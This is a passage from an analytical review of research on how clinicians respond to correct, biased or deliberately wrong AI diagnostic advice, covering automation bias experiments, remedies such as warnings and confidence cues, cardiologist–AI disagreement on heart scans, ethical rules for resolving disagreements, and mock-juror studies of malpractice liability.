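| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 |

Some accounts of the trial quote a gap of 14 points, although the difference between 84.9 and 73.3 is 11.6. The 14.0 figure is the same result after statistical adjustment, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The unadjusted gap for first-choice diagnoses is almost the same size, so the two are easy to confuse.

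Each of these figures averages three altered cases with three unaltered ones. If the errors did no harm in the unaltered cases, reasoning scores fell by about 23 points in the altered ones, to roughly 62%, and scores for first-choice diagnoses also fell to about 62%. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by MedPath, the best diagnosis earned full marks, a reasonable alternative half marks and a wrong one nothing. Physicians who copied every planted error would have scored close to zero on the altered cases, so most physicians did not simply follow the AI.

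In the registry entry, the gap between the groups is a measure of automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. A physician who gets a planted error also does not see the right answer that ChatGPT would have given her. If she could not have diagnosed the woman with drooping eyelids by herself, she would score lower with the altered advice than with the real advice, without giving up a right answer of her own. The 11.6-point gap combines this missed help with right answers that physicians gave up, and no one can tell from the trial how large each effect is.

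### Physicians who saw the outcome of every decision

Berger and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found hints that people may learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians immediate feedback on 60 patients each, but this did not correct the physicians' trust in a useless AI.

The 223 physicians, recruited online, imagined treating a made-up disease with a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw this label, decided whether to give the drug, and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

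The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. It worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and in neither group in the second, which had 118.

| | Experiment 1: high | Experiment 1: low | Experiment 2: high | Experiment 2: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
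| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions helped hide the error. In the first experiment, they gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would have recovered and only 48% of the "low" ones. A physician who looked only at each group's overall recovery rate would have thought the AI was right. She needed to compare treated patients across the two groups, since 70% of them recovered whatever their label. She also left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how they would have done without the drug.

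This explanation does not work for the second experiment, because both groups recovered equally often. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered anyway. That was good evidence that the drug did nothing, but the physicians still rated it moderately effective. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to a causal illusion, in which a treatment seems to work because people use it often and patients often recover. The average physician would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group. Physicians who treated more of the "low" patients also rated the drug higher for that group, which is consistent with a causal illusion but does not prove it.

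The ratings may exaggerate the physicians' confusion a little. The researchers calculated the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, but the scale ran only from "completely ineffective" to "completely effective". In both experiments, the ratings for the "high" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that number without considering the untreated patients. This would still be a serious error when judging a useless drug, but it is common in judging evidence and has little to do with AI. This error cannot explain why physicians gave lower ratings for the "low" group, where 70% of treated patients also recovered.

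Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable reading, that the physicians were sensibly deferring to a system that had more information than they did. The physicians had no experience with the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody had told them whether anyone had tested the AI. This is a good defence of their early decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

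This kind of feedback would probably work better if a hospital analysed it centrally. Its records could show whether treated patients do equally well under both labels, which is hard for one doctor to track from memory. But if doctors never treat the patients whom the AI labels as unlikely to benefit, even perfect records can't show that the label is wrong.

### Earlier results with biased predictions and invented readings

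The best-known earlier experiment is a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73% of the time on two cases without AI. They then saw AI predictions for six more cases. Three of the six predictions were systematically biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

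Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features, such as the thin bones of elderly patients. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and The Hospitalist report these changes from the unaided 73%, in percentage points:

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
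|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians mainly erred by diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. The researchers had expected the heat maps to reveal the bias, because a map that highlights bones is poor support for a diagnosis of pneumonia, but the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points. A clinician can use this clue only if she knows what the map represents and checks whether it makes sense.

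Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a CT scan to look for a possible tumour. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists thought they were testing several AI programs, but a researcher had made up all the results. Of the 90 results, 78 were right, 8 were false positives and 4 were false negatives.

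The radiologists did the first reading without AI and the other three with it. In one of the three, they believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's record, and in another, that the researchers would delete it. In the last reading, they again believed that the result would stay in the record, and the program also drew a box around anything suspicious. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions on the 12 patients for whom the AI was wrong.

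| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless CT scans (8 healthy patients) | 51.4 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Missed cancers (4 patients) | 2.7 | 33.0 | 26.7 | 20.7 |

Because the same radiologists had already read the same images alone, these figures do show the loss of right answers. For the healthy patients, the radiologists were right 48.6% of the time when reading alone and 14% with a wrong result on record, so r was at most 0.29. For the patients with cancer, r was about two-thirds. An unsure radiologist has good reason to order a CT scan, since a needless scan does far less harm than a missed tumour. This may be why false alarms swayed the radiologists more easily than false reassurance.

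The benefit of deleting the result is much less certain. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI if the disagreement will be recorded. The idea is plausible, but the study included only five radiologists after the researchers excluded a sixth who had seen through the cover story. They each read eight images, making 40 decisions in each condition, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two decisions. The reduction in missed cancers could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that no court or patient would see the record. The box seemed to help with missed cancers, but that session always came last, when the radiologists had seen every image three times.

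*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which other radiologists lost far more accuracy. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

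### Would the same advice from a colleague do as much harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a drop in accuracy after wrong AI advice does not show that doctors are especially easily misled by AI. If a respected neurologist had told the physicians in Pakistan that the woman had ALS, many of them might have agreed with that too.

To test the objection, researchers would have to give one group wrong advice from an AI and another group the same advice from a person. None of the four main experiments so far did this. The closest evidence among them is in the background to the study by Vinas and colleagues, who had earlier run the same task with internet volunteers without describing the labels as an AI's work. Those volunteers were misled in much the same way.

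In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how doctors responded to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a program as accurate as experts in the field, and half that it came from Dr S. Johnson, a radiologist with the same record.

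Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups, and its stated source made no clear difference. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought a machine had produced it, but they were no better at rejecting it. Doctors' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. Vinas and colleagues also found that physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the labels.

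This result supports the objection but does not prove that the source never matters. Doctors were slightly more accurate with Dr Johnson's advice, though the difference could be due to chance, and each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions. The scoring also gave full credit to a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis even if her alternative was wrong too, so wrong advice may have done more damage than the scores reflect.

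Gaube and colleagues also call doctors who accepted both wrong suggestions "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". About 28% of radiologists fell into each group, which is close to what chance alone would produce. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion, a quarter would reject both and a quarter would accept both. These results therefore give a hospital little reason to expect a fixed group of susceptible doctors whom it could retrain.

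The radiologists who gave up correct answers in the lung study showed automation bias, even if a colleague could have misled them just as easily. That possibility matters more for choosing a remedy. If the problem were too much faith in computers, teaching doctors about computers' weaknesses would help. If any confident suggestion has this effect, doctors need protection from hearing one too early, whether it comes from a computer or a colleague.

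Advice from software still differs in practice from advice from a colleague. As Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually look at a case themselves before they ask a colleague, and they can then discuss it. Software can show them a diagnosis for every patient before they have looked at anything. A faulty model can also mislead more people than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it.

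### Training, warnings and second checks

In the trial in Pakistan, wrong AI advice still misled physicians after a 20-hour training course. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it, though it is often cited as evidence that training does not work.

The same group tried a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The 72 physicians, all with AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those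 without, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is one of the more promising results, because the traffic light showed physicians which cases to check instead of making them suspicious of everything. However, it depends on the other models detecting the error. They would not necessarily make a mistake that researchers planted in ChatGPT's answer. But Zöller and colleagues found that models tend to make the same natural mistakes, so some wrong recommendations would get a green light. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

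*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a simpler safeguard, warnings, by asking people to classify images of tissue with the help of a biased AI. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students were less likely to follow wrong suggestions if they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias helped in the second experiment. In the third, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy because participants only had to see whether dark or light cells were more common. Errors could be harder to prevent in a real diagnosis. Warnings might also make automation neglect worse.

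There is little evidence that asking doctors to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion prevents the problems that early suggestions may cause. Bihorac mentions an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall. A doctor who answers first still has to decide whether to keep her answer when the AI disagrees.

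Explanations have a mixed record beyond the heat maps in the respiratory study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a map of the regions behind the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance. In a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, fluent explanations of wrong answers left physicians' accuracy steady but lowered other participants' accuracy by about 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors. So wrong advice does not always harm clinicians' accuracy, and those who know the task well seem most likely to resist it.

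### What planted errors can show about practice

In the Pakistan study, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong for the physicians who saw errors, and in the respiratory study half were biased. The share was 30% in the later part of the mammogram study, 25% in the comparison with Dr Johnson and 13% in the lung study. Researchers choose such high rates because they need enough errors to analyse. These experiments can still show how clinicians react to a wrong answer. They can also compare two designs fairly, such as advice with and without a traffic light, because both groups face the same errors.

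These experiments cannot show the overall harm from an AI system, which depends on how often it is wrong. The respiratory study allows a rough calculation. Clinicians gained 2.9 points on cases with the standard AI and lost 11.3 on cases with the biased one. They would lose about 4 points on average if the AI were biased on half of all cases, but gain about 1.5 if it were biased on one in ten. The break-even point is about one in five, or one in three with heat maps. Similarly, a 23-point loss on each altered case in Pakistan would lower the average by only about 2 points if one recommendation in ten were wrong.

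These calculations assume that clinicians react to an error in the same way whether errors are rare or common. But a doctor who keeps seeing mistakes may start to check everything, and one who has seen hundreds of right answers in a row may stop checking. If so, experiments with many errors would make clinicians look more careful than they are in practice. The large losses in the mammogram study, which began with ten right answers, are consistent with this, but the studies differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

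Planted errors also occur in different kinds of cases from real AI errors. Researchers often plant them in cases that the AI would have got right and that most doctors could solve, so the doctor would usually have been right without the advice. Real AI errors are more common in cases that doctors also find hard, so they more often confirm a doctor's wrong answer than change a right one. Experiments therefore probably overstate how often an AI mistake turns a right answer into a wrong one. On the other hand, a real error may be harder to spot than an invented test result.

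Evidence from ordinary care, where researchers have not planted the errors, is much scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 review, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

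## When the clinician and the AI disagree: heart scans, ethics and liability

In ordinary care, nobody has marked the AI's errors in advance. A clinician who disagrees with the software has to act before she can know whether the software is wrong, and she may later have to defend her choice to the patient, to colleagues or in court.

### Cardiologists and an AI reading the same heart scans

A stress echocardiogram is an ultrasound film of the heart at rest and then under strain from exercise or a drug. If a narrowed artery supplies too little blood to part of the heart muscle, that part may move poorly under strain. EchoGo Pro, an AI program, analyses the film and reports a high or low risk of severe coronary artery disease (an artery narrowed by at least 70%). *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared the program's reports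 with cardiologists' readings for 854 patients in a randomized trial.

| Cardiologist's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| No disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Unclear | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The cardiologists and the AI agreed on 512 patients, which is 60% of the total, or 82% of the 625 patients for whom both gave a clear answer. The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because most of these patients had no sign of disease. Two readers who diagnosed disease at the same rates as the cardiologists and the AI, but chose the patients at random, would still agree 74% of the time. Of the 151 patients in whom the cardiologists, the AI or both found disease, both found it in only 38.

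In some of the 113 disagreements, the cardiologist and the AI may both have been right. The cardiologists looked for heart walls that moved poorly, while the AI estimated whether an artery was severely narrowed. If a 60% narrowing affects the heart's movement, a cardiologist can correctly report disease while the AI correctly reports low risk. The study does not report what later tests found, so nobody can calculate the retention rate r or the adoption rate s from it.

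Disagreement was more common in patients who were already ill. The cardiologists and the AI disagreed on 28% of patients with known coronary disease and 16% of the others. The figures were 26% and 16% for patients with and without diabetes, and 22% and 14% for those with and without high blood pressure. Many patients have more than one of these conditions, so these separate comparisons do not show which condition matters. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because the AI has only the images, while a cardiologist also knows the patient's history.

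That is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if the AI read every group's scans equally well. The clinician and the AI easily agreed that healthy-looking hearts were healthy but rarely agreed on who had disease, so any group with more disease would produce more disagreements.

The AI rejected 222 scans, just over a quarter, because of poor image quality, so the cardiologists had no second reading to compare with their own for those patients. The cardiologists found only 10 scans unclear, and the AI rejected only three of those. The AI rejected scans from men more often than scans from women.

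### What cardiologists say they would do

Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 consultant cardiologists in the UK about AI tools in general. The cardiologists said that if they diagnosed coronary disease and an AI disagreed, they would need to be 69% confident in their diagnosis, on average, to take no further action. If they found no disease but the AI did, they would need to be 65% confident.

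Taken literally, these numbers mean that a cardiologist who was 65% sure a patient was healthy would leave a 35% chance of heart disease uninvestigated, even after a warning. Few would probably do that in a clinic, so the numbers are better read as roughly "fairly sure". Cardiologists with more confidence in AI needed to be surer of their own diagnosis before ignoring it, by about eight percentage points for each step on a five-point scale, though this was clear only when the AI had contradicted a diagnosis of disease.

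The cardiologists most often said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or go back to the patient's records, and only a few would do nothing. Mahdavi and colleagues see this as a tendency to seek confirmation rather than automation bias. However, the cardiologists were only saying what they would do. The radiologists in the experiment with Dr Johnson's advice also expressed doubts about AI, but wrong advice still misled them.

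Extra tests cost money and can do harm. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that one extra false alarm per hundred scans would cost the UK about £1.4 million a year, based on 61,000 scans. In the trial, the AI reported a high risk in 36 patients (4.2%) whom the cardiologist had cleared. If the same share of all UK scans led to an extra investigation, the UK would carry out about 2,600 more investigations a year, costing nearly £6 million at the same price per investigation. Some of these investigations would find real disease, but the trial data do not show how many.

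### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) set out the ethics literature's three general rules for settling such cases and object to all of them.

One rule is to defer to the AI. Its supporters argue that a well-tested system has learned from more cases than any doctor will see, often with labels from several experts, so its answer deserves more weight than one person's. Deferring is also fast. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often overstate how well AI performs, and that a doctor has to consider more than accuracy. The doctor also has the patient's account and a trained sense that something is wrong, and must be able to explain the decision to the patient. Whether the complaint about overstated accuracy holds depends on the system, and the ear doctors in Seoul would have done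 better by deferring every time.

The opposite rule is that the human overrules the AI. It draws on laws and guidelines that keep a person in control, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. The rule makes it clear who is responsible, and patients may find it easier to accept. But Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines give no method for deciding when to overrule the AI, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could reject good advice. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode the ride's computerized safety system.

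The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose the remaining rule, which is to call in another doctor whenever the AI contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. Unlike a program, a second doctor can exchange reasons with the first and share responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time and that the new doctor may propose a third answer or have the same human biases as the first. The rule also requires no second opinion when the doctor and the AI agree, although both may be wrong.

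The table applies each rule to the 625 patients with two clear readings of their heart scans.

| Rule | Retention rate r | Adoption rate s | Patients diagnosed with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | 0 | 1 | 74 |
| Overrule the AI | 1 | 0 | 115 |
| Ask another doctor | Depends on that doctor | Depends on that doctor | Between 38 and 151 |

With either of the first two rules, the team can only match the partner it follows. A second opinion could do better than both, and here it would require a second reading for 18% of the patients. When Berger and colleagues simulated second readers who had not seen the earlier answers, r and s added up to only 1.18. Kempt and Nagel's second doctor would instead discuss the case with the first. She can then learn something she could not see in the image, but the first doctor can also pass on a mistake.

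### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreements

Philosophers have also tried to sort conflicts by cause before choosing a response. Suppose a doctor and an AI program assess three women for breast cancer. For the first, the doctor mistakenly copies the wrong treatment history from the file, while the program's answer reflects the right one. For the second, the program malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. In both cases, the response is to follow the assessment without the error.

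For the third woman, the doctor sees no cancer and the program reports an early one. This is a meaningful disagreement because neither has made an obvious error and the doctor can see how the program might have reached its result. On this view, the doctor should treat the program's answer much as she would a colleague's, and reject it only if she has a reason. She makes the final decision, and has the right to be wrong, because software cannot take responsibility for a patient.

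The account partly defends doctors. If a doctor has to justify herself every time she departs from the software's answer, she may stop proposing unusual diagnoses, or wait for that answer and agree with it. Her expertise then no longer informs the decision, although she is still accountable for it.

The three women's situations look alike until someone finds the error. A doctor who has copied the wrong history thinks she is having a meaningful disagreement. The categories still suggest checking the file and the image for a plain error before weighing opinions. But being able to follow a program's reasoning is weak evidence that it is right. In several experiments, heat maps and fluent explanations gave doctors reasoning they could follow, but often did little to help them reject wrong answers.

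### Why no rule fits every disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues test the rules on an invented case. A 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness has a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, so blood thinners are risky. An AI recommends a full dose. The doctor, Dr Parker, prefers to give none and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines do not settle the question.

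Dr Parker and the AI might disagree because they have different evidence. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard how much they fear another bleed, whereas the AI may have little more than the scan. Or they might have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently, since one plan guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. They might also disagree about what matters most, which is partly for the patient to decide.

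Deferring to the AI would ignore what the patient has told Dr Parker. Overruling it would discard a warning that might lead her to reconsider. Asking a colleague could delay a treatment that works only if it starts promptly. Pozzi and colleagues point out that she has other options, such as a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. They conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be a mistake, and that a disagreement can be useful because it reveals uncertainty the doctor might have missed.

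One rule cannot cover every disagreement between a clinician and an AI, but the proposed alternative would be demanding for a busy doctor. Compromise is not always possible, since a radiologist must either report a fracture or not. Where it is possible, it can combine the drawbacks of both plans. The radiologists who moved their probability estimates partway towards CheXpert's were no more accurate as a result.

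A hospital could instead set different defaults for different kinds of disagreement. If the AI lacks information the doctor has, she can check whether that information explains the difference. If both have read the same image and there is time, a second reader can look at it without seeing either answer. If the dispute is about which risk to take, the patient should hear about both plans. The cardiologists in the survey already do some of this when they go back to the records before ordering a test.

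### What mock jurors think of a doctor who overruled the AI

A doctor who overrules the AI and is wrong may face a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios report of 23 November (Bettelheim, 2026), gives figures on how jurors might view such a doctor. The figures come from a study in *NEJM AI* that is more than a year old, led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the lung X-ray experiment with kept and deleted AI results.

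According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a scan, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

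| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist's reading and the harm to the patient were the same in every version of a case, so the differences between versions come from what participants read about the AI.

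Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic that never fails. That may partly explain why jurors are harsher on a radiologist who clears a scan after an AI warning, but they also have a sensible reason. She ignored a warning that a colleague without AI never received. Whether ignoring it was careless depends on how often such warnings are false. If nine in ten of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses one after a careful look has behaved normally. Participants who learned the AI's error rates were more lenient towards the radiologist.

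The only warning any of these jurors read about was correct. A radiologist may correctly dismiss hundreds of false alarms, but those patients have no reason to sue her, so jurors never hear about their cases.

These opinions are based on a written summary, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages are not predictions of real verdicts. The comparison between versions is more reliable.

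In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people judged the brain bleed case again. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after the AI's warning. She missed the bleed in both versions, but the second routine looks more careful and keeps a record of her own judgement. There is little evidence that reading a scan before seeing the AI's result makes doctors more accurate, so a hospital that adopted this routine might do more to protect its radiologists from liability than to protect its patients.

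### Advice that departs from standard care

Lawyers once expected the opposite problem, that doctors would be afraid to follow AI. Courts tend to favour standard care, so a doctor who accepts an AI's unusual recommendation for a particular patient might be held liable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

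Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
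|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, they judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI.

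A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give standard care departs from both the AI and normal practice, so a low rating could reflect either. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. US laypeople rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German physicians, the difference was 0.76 points for a nonstandard dose, while the smaller difference for a standard dose could be due to chance. Agreement with the AI can therefore partly excuse an unusual decision, and disagreement can make even standard care look slightly less reasonable.

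The effects are modest. Every average is above the middle of the scale, so even the doctor who went against both the AI and normal practice seemed fairly reasonable to most people. The researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants, mostly for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. They collected the data in 2023 and 2024, and opinions about AI may have changed since.

### Is it negligent to ignore a more accurate AI?

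*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines legal duty rather than jurors' impressions, specifically whether a doctor in England is negligent if she ignores an AI that is right more often than doctors are. Under a test from 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. A 1997 case added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that new technology has made indefensible.

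Simple arithmetic supports the argument for negligence. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right in 27 of every 34 cases, so a doctor who insists on her own answer without a special reason has a 79% chance of being wrong. If the AI's answer is easy to check and the disease is serious, it is hard to call her insistence reasonable care.

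Berz replies that negligence concerns this doctor and this patient, and an average describes neither. The same arithmetic supports her argument. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, like the AI, each is right in half of their disagreements. If the doctor is right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only about a third. A court would need to know how accurate this doctor is on this kind of case, and hospitals rarely have that figure. The patient may also belong to a group that the AI was not trained on, such as people with a rare condition. A duty to follow the average could then improve care overall while regularly harming a minority.

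Berz would recognise a doctor's duty to engage with the AI's advice only if three conditions are met. Regulators must have approved the system, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it for this use. The doctor must also be able to understand in clinical terms why the system made its recommendation. Even then, she can depart from the advice, but she should be able to give a reason beyond general unease about computers. Berz thinks doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI.

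The condition about understanding is the most debatable. Berz argues that it is unfair to hold doctors responsible for advice they have no way to question. But trial evidence that patients do better when doctors follow a system seems a better reason to follow it than a plausible explanation. Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, so a legal test that relied on them might favor the wrong systems.

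Following the AI is not automatically safe either. Berz gives the example of a program that fails to flag a brain tumour, and the doctor orders no more tests. If the program had official endorsement, relying on it would normally count as reasonable. It might not if the patient's symptoms suggested a tumour, or if the doctor used the program for something outside its approved purpose.

Records will matter in both kinds of case. English courts can hold missing evidence against a party that had a duty to keep it, and the EU's AI Act requires hospitals and other users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Deleting an AI's result could therefore leave a hospital worse off in court, even though it may have made radiologists slightly more willing to disagree with the AI in the lung X-ray study. Berz suggests recording what the AI advised and why the doctor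 accepted or rejected it.

### Who else could pay

If a patient sues only the doctor, the doctor carries the risk of a disagreement that others helped create. The hospital may have chosen the software and required the doctor to use it, and the developer set the threshold for its alarms. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a heart screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians when AI they have used as intended harms patients. The association also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform, and hospitals to be held responsible for harmful errors when they make a product compulsory.

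If such a law protected doctors who followed bad advice from the AI but not those who rejected good advice, following the AI would become the safer choice in every dispute. A law that also protected reasonable, documented decisions to overrule the AI would not create this incentive.

### Patients' reactions to less testing

Patients may also see that the doctor and the AI disagreed, because both readings can appear in their records. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had just had a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each person randomly received one of four results. The low-risk result was a 7 mm lump with a 1–2% chance of cancer and a repeat scan in six months. The medium-risk result was a 9 mm lump with a 5–15% chance of cancer and an immediate scan of another type.

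| | Radiologist alone: low risk | Both: low risk | Radiologist medium, AI low | Radiologist low, AI medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Would follow the radiologist's advice | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | 6.82 |

Participants penalized the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did, but not the one who recommended more. They did not know who was right, and no patient in the story had been harmed. The radiologist who recommended waiting gave the same advice as the one who worked alone, so the AI's disagreement caused the 15-point drop in the share of participants who would follow that advice.

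It is less certain that recommending more testing carries no penalty. No group heard a radiologist recommend the immediate scan without an AI. Many people like to have more tests, and about 40% of these participants said they generally prefer to do everything possible. This group was especially favourable to the radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI, and their approval may have hidden some loss of confidence caused by the AI's disagreement. People who generally prefer to avoid treatment agreed less with the radiologist who wanted more testing, but they did not clearly side with the one who wanted less.

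### Pressure and the two rates

Jurors and patients both push a doctor towards the answer that leads to more tests. Dismissing an AI's warning of disease is risky for her, but she can order tests for disease the AI did not flag without much fear of complaint. Among the heart patients, only the AI flagged disease in 36 cases, and only the doctor suspected it in 77. A cardiologist who always took the safer course for herself would treat all 113 as possible disease.

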